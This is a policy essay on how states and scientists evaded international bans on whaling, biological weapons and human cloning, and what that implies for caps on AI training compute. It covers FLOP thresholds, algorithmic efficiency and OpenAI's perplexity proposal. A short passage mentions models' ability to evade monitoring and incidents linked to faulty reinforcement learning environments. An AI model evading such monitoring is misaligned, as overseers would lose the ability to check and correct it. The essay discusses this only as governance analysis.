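# How International Bans on Whaling, Bioweapons and Human Cloning Were Evaded, and What That Means for Limits on AI Training Compute

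## What the bans forbid and what a compute cap would limit

A compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers have drafted treaties that would impose one worldwide, mostly because they worry that companies could build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. No state has yet accepted such a cap. Governments have tried before to stop activities that were profitable, militarily useful or scientifically tempting, and states, firms and scientists found ways around those bans. Commercial whaling, biological weapons and human cloning are among the better-documented cases. Whaling has a binding treaty and a standing commission, biological weapons have a binding treaty but no inspectors, and cloning has no worldwide treaty.

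### The three bans

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946, after earlier agreements had failed to stop overhunting. They wanted to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry could continue in an orderly way. The working rules are in an annex, the Schedule, which sets catch limits, methods and protected areas. Member governments meet as the International Whaling Commission (IWC) and can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters vote, without negotiating a new treaty.

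In 1982 they used that power to add paragraph 10(e), known as the whaling moratorium. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* gives its wording, which sets the catch limit for killing whales "for commercial purposes" at zero for all stocks, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) quotes another clause of the paragraph, which committed the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to a comprehensive assessment by 1990 at the latest. The IWC's report for 1997–98 listed the zero limits as unchanged, and they remain in place in 2026. The ban covers only commercial killing, so subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples and whaling for research fall outside it. The convention doesn't define "whale", and members still disagree about whether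 it covers dolphins and porpoises.

The biological weapons ban is broader on paper. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development Production and Stockpiling* (1972), usually called the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), commits each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. A weapons project and a vaccine project may need the same microbe, so the difference between them is largely their purpose. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the treaty was the first multilateral one to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 parties.

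The Biological Weapons Convention has only 15 articles, and none creates an inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, as Russia did in 2022, but no international body routinely inspects laboratories. States spent years negotiating a protocol to fill this gap, but the talks failed in 2001, when the US ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the draft (Dando and Whitby 2025). Mahley argued that the traditional approach to arms control, however well it had worked elsewhere, was "not a workable structure for biological weapons".

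Human cloning has the patchiest rules of the three. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning in 2005, on a divided vote, after states had failed to agree on a treaty. A binding 1998 protocol of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, but it applies only to states that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has done so. Otherwise, countries set their own rules. Britain bans reproductive cloning but can license research on cloned embryos. The United States has no federal ban and only some states have their own laws, so the same work can be legal in one place and a crime in another.

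### How AI training uses compute

A large language model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers (weights) used to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the developer's computers feed text through the network, compare each prediction with the word fragment (token) that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists therefore has to look at what goes into training.

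The usual measure of that input is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. For a standard network the total is easy to estimate. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that many proposals use as a unit of capacity, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in real training, so 2,000 of them would need about three months. A treaty can cap the total operations in a training run, the speed of a cluster of chips, or both.

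A compute cap also has to define "operation". In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) counts single-precision operations, which work on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so if a treaty used Miotti's exact wording, they could dispute whether those operations count.

Training usually has two stages. The first, pretraining, is the prediction exercise described above. The second, post-training, reshapes the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. A rule that covered only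 pretraining would therefore miss a large part of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each token and uses the same kinds of chip as training, so the presence of a large data centre does not show whether it is being used for training or inference. The two also overlap. During reinforcement learning the model has to generate many attempts, which is the same computation as inference but is done to train the model.

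*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists compute, data and algorithms as drivers of AI progress. Drafters choose to limit compute because data and algorithms are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset at almost no cost, and an employee can memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the bulk of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. Scher and colleagues add that frontier development takes thousands of these chips and that they are expensive; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

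A fixed compute cap limits AI ability less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would, after three years, produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 27 times as much compute. They therefore propose restricting some AI research as well, which is far more intrusive for a state than counting chips.

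A cap on training also can't stop people from running a model that already exists. If that model can do catastrophic harm when run, inference needs controls too. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions two options, detecting prohibited workloads or verifying that chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues say inference also needs controls if AI can do much of the work of AI development. AI may soon be able to do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had become the main force behind a sharp acceleration since the summer.

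### Where compute limits stand in December 2026

No binding international cap exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and notes that they depend on tools, such as on-chip meters, that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open, while the other four name thresholds above which training becomes illegal, and these vary a thousandfold. Scher and colleagues, whose draft is the strictest of those four, concede that the political will for it is missing.

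Some laws already use training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which developers owe certain duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer may exceed either threshold by any amount if it meets these obligations.

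*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress as of 4 December, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a cap because it would let the government require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious candidate for such an input. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

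The laboratories' own proposals mostly limit something other than training compute. In September, Amodei proposed "pacing", which would give companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, and specified that this did not mean halting training. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called a pause infeasible and undesirable but asked for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic has already begun to limit itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

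OpenAI's leaders took a different position on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each successive threshold. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Kaplan was more welcoming and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

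All of this is voluntary or unfinished, and the diplomacy is even harder. In September, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. It also reported that Amodei concedes it may not be possible to reach a limit the United States and China could verify.

### Five routes around a ban

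People often use "evasion" for anything that defeats the purpose of a ban. Much of what critics of whaling and cloning call evasion was legal, or at least arguably legal, when it happened. The table lists five ways around a ban, with an example of each and the general form it might take under a compute cap.

| Route | Example | Legal standing | Possible form under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
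| Exemption: using a clause that permits the activity for a stated purpose | Japan licensed its own fleet to kill whales for research, and the meat went on sale | Contested | A large training run in the name of safety research |
| Relabeling: describing the activity so that it falls outside the ban | Missouri's 2006 ban on human cloning defined cloning as implanting the embryo, which left scientists free to create cloned embryos for research | Lawful | A dispute over whether a run counts as training |
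| Opt-out: taking a lawful step that leaves a state unbound | Norway objected to the 1982 whaling decision and resumed commercial hunting in 1993 | Lawful | A state that never joins, or withdraws |
| False records: reporting less than the true amount | Soviet whaling fleets under-reported their catches for decades, mostly before the moratorium | Breach | Understated FLOP totals or chip counts |
| Covert programme: doing the banned thing in secret while claiming to comply | The Soviet Union built up a vast biological weapons programme after joining the BWC | Breach | An undeclared data centre |

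Lawful avoidance and breach call for different remedies. Norway avoided the whaling ban lawfully by openly filing an objection under a procedure in the whaling convention. Inspectors would have made no difference, and only a different treaty text could have closed that route. The Soviet fleets broke rules that were already clear, so tighter definitions would not have stopped them, but an independent observer on board might have.

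Japan's research whaling falls somewhere between the two. The convention lets governments issue special permits for research, and Japan said its programmes complied, while opponents saw them as commercial whaling under another name. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme of the time fell outside the exemption. By then Japan had spent 27 years whaling under research permits after the moratorium took hold.

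## Choosing the quantity to cap

### The Blue Whale Unit

A treaty can cap only what people can count, which is rarely exactly what worries its drafters. From the 1930s until 1972, whaling nations stated Antarctic catch limits in Blue Whale Units. Whaling companies had devised the unit to limit oil production, so it weighted whales by how much oil they yielded. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The International Whaling Commission adopted the unit and, in its first seasons, allowed the Antarctic fleets a combined 16,000 units a year.

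A single total can let fleets overhunt one species without exceeding the limit. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the blue whale stock can lose 1,000 animals a year without shrinking, and the fin whale stock 20,000. If two fin whales count as one blue whale unit, that makes 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 units, and a well-informed commission might set the limit there. But the fleets could also reach that limit by killing 4,000 blue whales and 14,000 fin whales (4,000 + 7,000 = 11,000), taking four times as many blue whales as the stock can bear.

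Whalers had good reason to hunt this way, since one blue whale filled a unit and it took six sei whales to do the same. Fin whales kept the fleets in business after blue whales became scarce, and gunners went on shooting any blue whales they met. If the fleets had hunted only blue whales, scarcity would have protected the species by making expeditions unprofitable. The fleets depleted the blue whales, moved on to fin whales, and by the mid-1960s were taking mostly sei whales.

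In 1963 a committee of scientists advised the IWC to drop the unit and set a limit for each species. The commission did so in 1972, and from the mid-1970s it set limits for each stock under its New Management Procedure. Soviet fleets were also falsifying their catch reports, but the unit would have failed even if every captain had reported honestly.

### FLOP as a common unit

FLOP is a common unit of the same kind. It counts every operation equally, whether the operation is used for pretraining or reinforcement learning and whether the run is designed well or badly, though these operations can add very different amounts of ability. A developer under a cap will use its allowance where it adds the most ability.

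The total is at least easy to estimate. For a model with 70 billion weights (also known as parameters) and 15 trillion training tokens, about the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, the usual formula gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula should count only the weights a model uses for each token, which in many newer models are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, so counting them all would overstate its pretraining compute eighteenfold. Number formats also affect the count. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counts them in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher figure. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers therefore can't count each operation as half.

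Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why they settled for FLOP, a rough measure. They would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can measure those before training. Developers can estimate FLOP before they start, so a regulator can refuse permission in time, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the total. The institute concedes that the link between FLOP and ability is loose, particularly for post-training.

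### The limits in the draft treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the numbers in four 2025 proposals: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The chip counts in the last column are based on an H100's theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

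| Proposal | Training banned above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Limits on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Over 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None stated | None stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s); ban above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
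| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s); ban above 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

The 70-billion-weight model above would be illegal under the first proposal. Under the other three, its total compute would be legal, and under the last two it would be too small to require a licence.

Scher and colleagues propose the most elaborate system for enforcing their limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its Executive Council and each hold a veto. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips and supervise training. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using existing models and train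 them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. This separate limit on post-training works roughly as species quotas did in whaling, because it stops a developer from moving its whole allowance to the stage where compute yields the largest gains.

The main argument for a low limit is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It also expected a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, during which models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would become more capable. A limit below the compute developers already use would have precedents. Scher and colleagues point to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

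A high limit permits more useful work and is easier to enforce. The institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many companies and some universities could afford. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

But the highest limits may no longer restrict much. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any of these runs or slowed Anthropic's progress this year, though it might still prevent a much larger run in future.

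### How a fixed limit decays

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap allows what would originally have taken:

cap × *g*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, three years after a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was set, a developer could train a model within the cap that would originally have needed 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the limit Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

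The latest measured rate these drafters give is three, which is probably too low by now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend, but gives no figure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models and found a sharp break in February 2026. Loss, the error that pretraining reduces, had been falling by about 0.022 a year and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. This doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, since OpenAI may also have used more compute. Without those compute figures, outsiders can't work out a new value for *g*. But how much a cap allows over time is very sensitive to *g*. If *g* were 10, for illustration, the strictest cap in the table would after three years allow training that needs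 10²⁷ FLOP today, making it as loose as the loosest caps are now.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of ordinary progress. Their list of approved techniques is partly meant to deal with such jumps by keeping new inventions out of monitored runs. But it wouldn't affect runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor.

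### Lowering the limit by vote or by formula

To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the coalition would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. If *g* is 3, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. The cluster limit would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, which is less than a single chip. Inspectors are unlikely to find sites anywhere near that small, so lowering the cap can delay growth in ability but can't continue indefinitely.

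Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any member can veto it. If the Director-General lowered the cap while China or the United States had a promising project just under the old one, that country could restore the old cap by refusing its consent.

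A formula could reverse that default. The treaty might divide the cap by three every year unless all council members agreed to suspend the cut, so any one member could keep the limit falling by veto. The IWC took nine years to abandon the Blue Whale Unit, which is a good argument for such a rule, since members who profit from a loose limit can usually find reasons to put off a vote.

The IWC later adopted a formula, the New Management Procedure, which required it to stop commercial hunting of any stock that had fallen more than 10% below its most productive level. The rule was automatic, but scientists often couldn't agree on how many whales there were or what the most productive level was, so the dispute moved from the quota to the estimates. A formula tied to a measured rate of algorithmic progress would invite the same dispute, with companies holding most of the data. A fixed yearly cut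 avoids this, but it would be needlessly harsh if the research restrictions worked well and too slow after a breakthrough like the transformer.

A fixed yearly cut combined with the Director-General's emergency power is probably the better option. The limit would keep falling unless the council acted to stop it, and the technical body could respond to a sudden jump. The limit would also need a floor. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² in a little over four years, and the institute chose 10²² as its monitoring threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

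### Cluster speed and capability scores

Some drafters also limit how fast a cluster of chips may compute. Inspectors can check this from the hardware before a training run starts. Because total compute is speed multiplied by time, a speed limit also restricts how much compute a cluster can use in a given period. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, a cluster running at the maximum legal speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap, so in practice developers would reach the speed limit first.

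The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar calculation for its own draft. Sixteen H100s running at their theoretical peak would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five years at a realistic 40% of peak. At peak speed, the same chips could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. The cluster limit therefore supports the main ban well but supports the ban on heavy post-training rather poorly.

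Another drawback of speed limits is that they cover data centres that only run existing models for customers, since these use the same chips. Companies already operate sites with more than 100,000 such chips. Applying a speed limit also requires deciding which chips belong to one cluster. Scher and colleagues group chips that share a site, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network.

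Capability scores come much closer to measuring what people fear. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Measuring pretraining compute alone would not reveal this. But a model can be scored only once it exists, and testers may fail to bring out everything it can do. A regulator could use a score to stop a company from releasing a model, but not from creating it.

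### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's measure, perplexity, scores how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance scores roughly 4. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models on this measure and base shared safety standards on it. Eight days later, the company's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

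Under the proposal, developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they understood their models' behavior better and had better tools to monitor it. Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date for it, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI did publish figures for its own models, whose log perplexity has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 now.

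A perplexity cap appeals for a treaty mainly because, unlike a FLOP cap, it doesn't weaken as pretraining algorithms improve. If a developer finds an algorithm that gets more out of each operation during pretraining, its model's perplexity falls faster and reaches the limit sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason. Developers can also track loss while they train, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit.

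Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's Chinese account of the reply, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

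Kaplan's second point is that the number is easy to game. A developer could, with almost no effort, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. This is a serious defect in a treaty measure, because a state could evade a cap on loss without hiding anything, whereas to evade a cap on compute it would have to hide chips. Mowshowitz adds that companies are hard to compare because scores depend on the test data and on how text is split into tokens. OpenAI, for example, tested its models on its own private code. An international body would have to run every model on test text that no developer had trained on.

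The remaining objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also highlights Anthropic's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

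Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and a cap would push companies to improve whatever it didn't cover.

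Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would make poor legal limits on their own because most of them require a finished model, but a technical body could use them to judge when a FLOP limit has become too loose. A drafter who wants to stop a run before it starts still has to write the ban in FLOP, with a separate allowance for post-training and a limit on cluster speed as a backstop. Perplexity and capability scores are more useful for deciding when to lower the FLOP limit faster than the schedule requires.

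## Defining the banned activity: human cloning and the renaming of techniques

A FLOP limit applies to a model or a training run, so a treaty has to define where one ends and the next begins. Legislators who wanted to ban human cloning had a similar problem. People used "cloning" for a laboratory procedure, for the embryo it produces, and for the birth of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Governments disagreed about which of these to forbid, and scientists who hoped to keep using the procedure had a reason to call it something else.

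### How cloning by nuclear transfer works

Scientists clone mammals by somatic cell nuclear transfer, which British lawyers call cell nuclear replacement. They take an unfertilised egg, remove its chromosomes and insert the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, often by fusing the two cells with a pulse of electricity. Without sperm to start the egg dividing, they use chemicals or electricity instead. After five or six days, a human egg treated this way may become a blastocyst, a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells. Its outer layer could form a placenta, and the cells inside could form a body with almost the same DNA as the person who supplied the body cell.

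A researcher and someone trying to clone a baby follow the same steps until they have a blastocyst. The person who wants a baby then transfers it to a uterus, while the researcher takes it apart to grow stem cells, which might one day provide tissue that the donor's immune system accepts.

Ian Wilmut's team in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, with one live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon grew stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. But each improvement in the research technique makes cloning a person easier, because the two procedures share steps.

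By the late 1990s supporters of the research were calling it "therapeutic cloning", to distinguish it from "reproductive cloning". Some soon wanted to drop the word "cloning" too. In 2002 the American scientists Bert Vogelstein, Bruce Alberts and Kenneth Shine suggested "nuclear transplantation" in an appeal in *Science* entitled "Please Don't Call It Cloning!". Opponents replied that the embryo was a clone however it was used, and that "therapeutic" described a hope, since nobody had yet treated a patient with the method. The wording mattered legally because a ban on cloning would end the research if "cloning" meant making the embryo, but not if it meant implanting it.

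### The United Nations negotiations

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. Nearly every government already opposed reproductive cloning, so the two countries hoped a narrow ban could take effect before anyone cloned a child. The proposal was narrower than Germany's own law, which also banned cloning embryos for research.

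The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban all human cloning. They argued that a partial ban would in effect approve creating embryos in order to destroy them. They also thought it would be unenforceable, because once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop someone from implanting one.

In November 2003 the Assembly's Legal Committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years, which the Assembly later shortened to one. Belgium then offered a draft that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. Supporters of a total ban rejected this draft, and in late 2004 the delegates gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration.

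The UN Legal Committee approved the text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life.

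The phrase "inasmuch as" in the UN text can mean "because" or "to the extent that". *General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*, by C-Fam, a Catholic group that had campaigned for a total ban, used the first reading and welcomed the text as a ban on all human cloning. A state that licensed cloning research could use the second reading and keep its policy. Opponents said the split vote had deprived the text of political weight in any case, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005).

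Almost everyone condemned reproductive cloning, but there is still no worldwide treaty against it because governments couldn't agree about cloning embryos for research, which uses the same technique. Negotiations on compute could also fail to produce a treaty if states that want to stop all frontier development refuse to sign a narrower limit. Leaving each state free to be stricter may not be enough to win them over, as Belgium's draft on cloning showed.

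### Britain's definition of an embryo

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required a licence to create or use a human embryo outside the body. ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* records that the Act defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Fertilisation was then the only known way to make one. Parliament had thought about cloning, and a separate clause forbade replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. But the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep replaced the nucleus of an egg, which neither clause mentioned.

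Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, argued in court that the regulator had no power to license cloned embryos. Mr Justice Crane agreed on 15 November 2001, holding in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* that an embryo made without fertilisation fell outside the Act. The ruling temporarily removed the legal controls on cloning, which Quintavalle opposed. As Mayor noted in *UK Court of Appeal agrees CNR clones are embryos*, people could then carry out this kind of cloning without breaking the law.

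Parliament responded within three weeks. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December, made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with up to ten years in prison. The Act didn't cover research, a gap the Court of Appeal closed in January 2002 when it reversed the ruling in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*.

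The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the Court of Appeal in March 2003. Lord Bingham said courts should give effect to Parliament's purpose, according to *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make them. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat statutes as "always speaking", which lets them apply old words to present conditions.

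Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* describes a "huge sigh of relief" from legislators and scientists. But Britain had a court that could settle the question for everyone. Treaty law also requires states to read a text in light of its purpose, yet most treaties have no court that every party must obey. If China and the United States disagreed about whether a new method counted as training, each could keep its own reading for years.

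Parliament replaced the definition in 2008. An embryo is now a live human embryo however it was made, and clinics may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. A permitted embryo must come from an egg and a sperm and have unaltered DNA. Anyone with a new technique must persuade Parliament or ministers to permit it before using it on patients. In 2015 Parliament permitted mitochondrial donation, in which doctors move the nucleus from one egg or embryo to another so that a child doesn't inherit certain diseases.

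Scher and colleagues take the same approach to AI with their list of approved training techniques. Under such a list, inventors must wait for approval before using a new method, whereas a list of forbidden methods would leave the method legal until the regulator banned it. The disadvantage is that useful inventions have to wait too, and someone has to be able to judge them.

### Missouri and altered nuclear transfer

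In November 2006 Missouri's voters approved a constitutional amendment by about 51% to 49%. It bans human cloning but defines cloning as implanting in a uterus "anything other than the product of fertilization" in order to start a pregnancy. Making a cloned embryo in a laboratory isn't cloning under this definition. The amendment also protects stem-cell research that federal law allows, so the state legislature couldn't ban the procedure that many voters would have called cloning. James and Virginia Stowers, who had founded a research institute in Kansas City, provided most of the roughly $30 million behind the campaign for the amendment.

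Opponents called this a deception, but supporters had a serious argument for the distinction. An embryo in a dish can't become a child unless someone implants it, and a law can forbid implantation. The main objections to reproductive cloning, such as the miscarriages and deformities seen in cloned animals, don't apply to an embryo that nobody will implant. People who think a week-old embryo has little moral status could reasonably say that using one word for both practices misled the public.

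Using separate names didn't resolve the objection to creating and destroying embryos, which the research involves, or the worry that research would perfect the technique for others to misuse. Stating clearly at the start of the amendment that it permitted cloned embryos for research would have been more honest, but it might have lost the vote.

William Hurlbut, a physician on the US President's Council on Bioethics, tried to settle the dispute by changing what the technique produced. In his 2004 proposal, altered nuclear transfer, a scientist first switches off a gene in the donor nucleus, such as *CDX2*, which the outer layer of the blastocyst needs. The egg still divides and yields stem cells, but it can't form a working placenta. Hurlbut argued that something that never had the capacity for organised development was not an embryo, so destroying it was not wrong.

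Alexander Meissner and Rudolf Jaenisch showed in mice in 2005 that the method could produce stem cells. Critics, including the stem-cell biologist Douglas Melton, replied that the method appeared to make embryos with a defect, since embryos without the gene develop much as usual until the blastocyst stage. Both sides would have had an arguable case under a ban on making "embryos". Most laboratories soon lost interest because Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary adult cells into similar stem cells, using mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007.

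### Clinics abroad and techniques the old definitions missed

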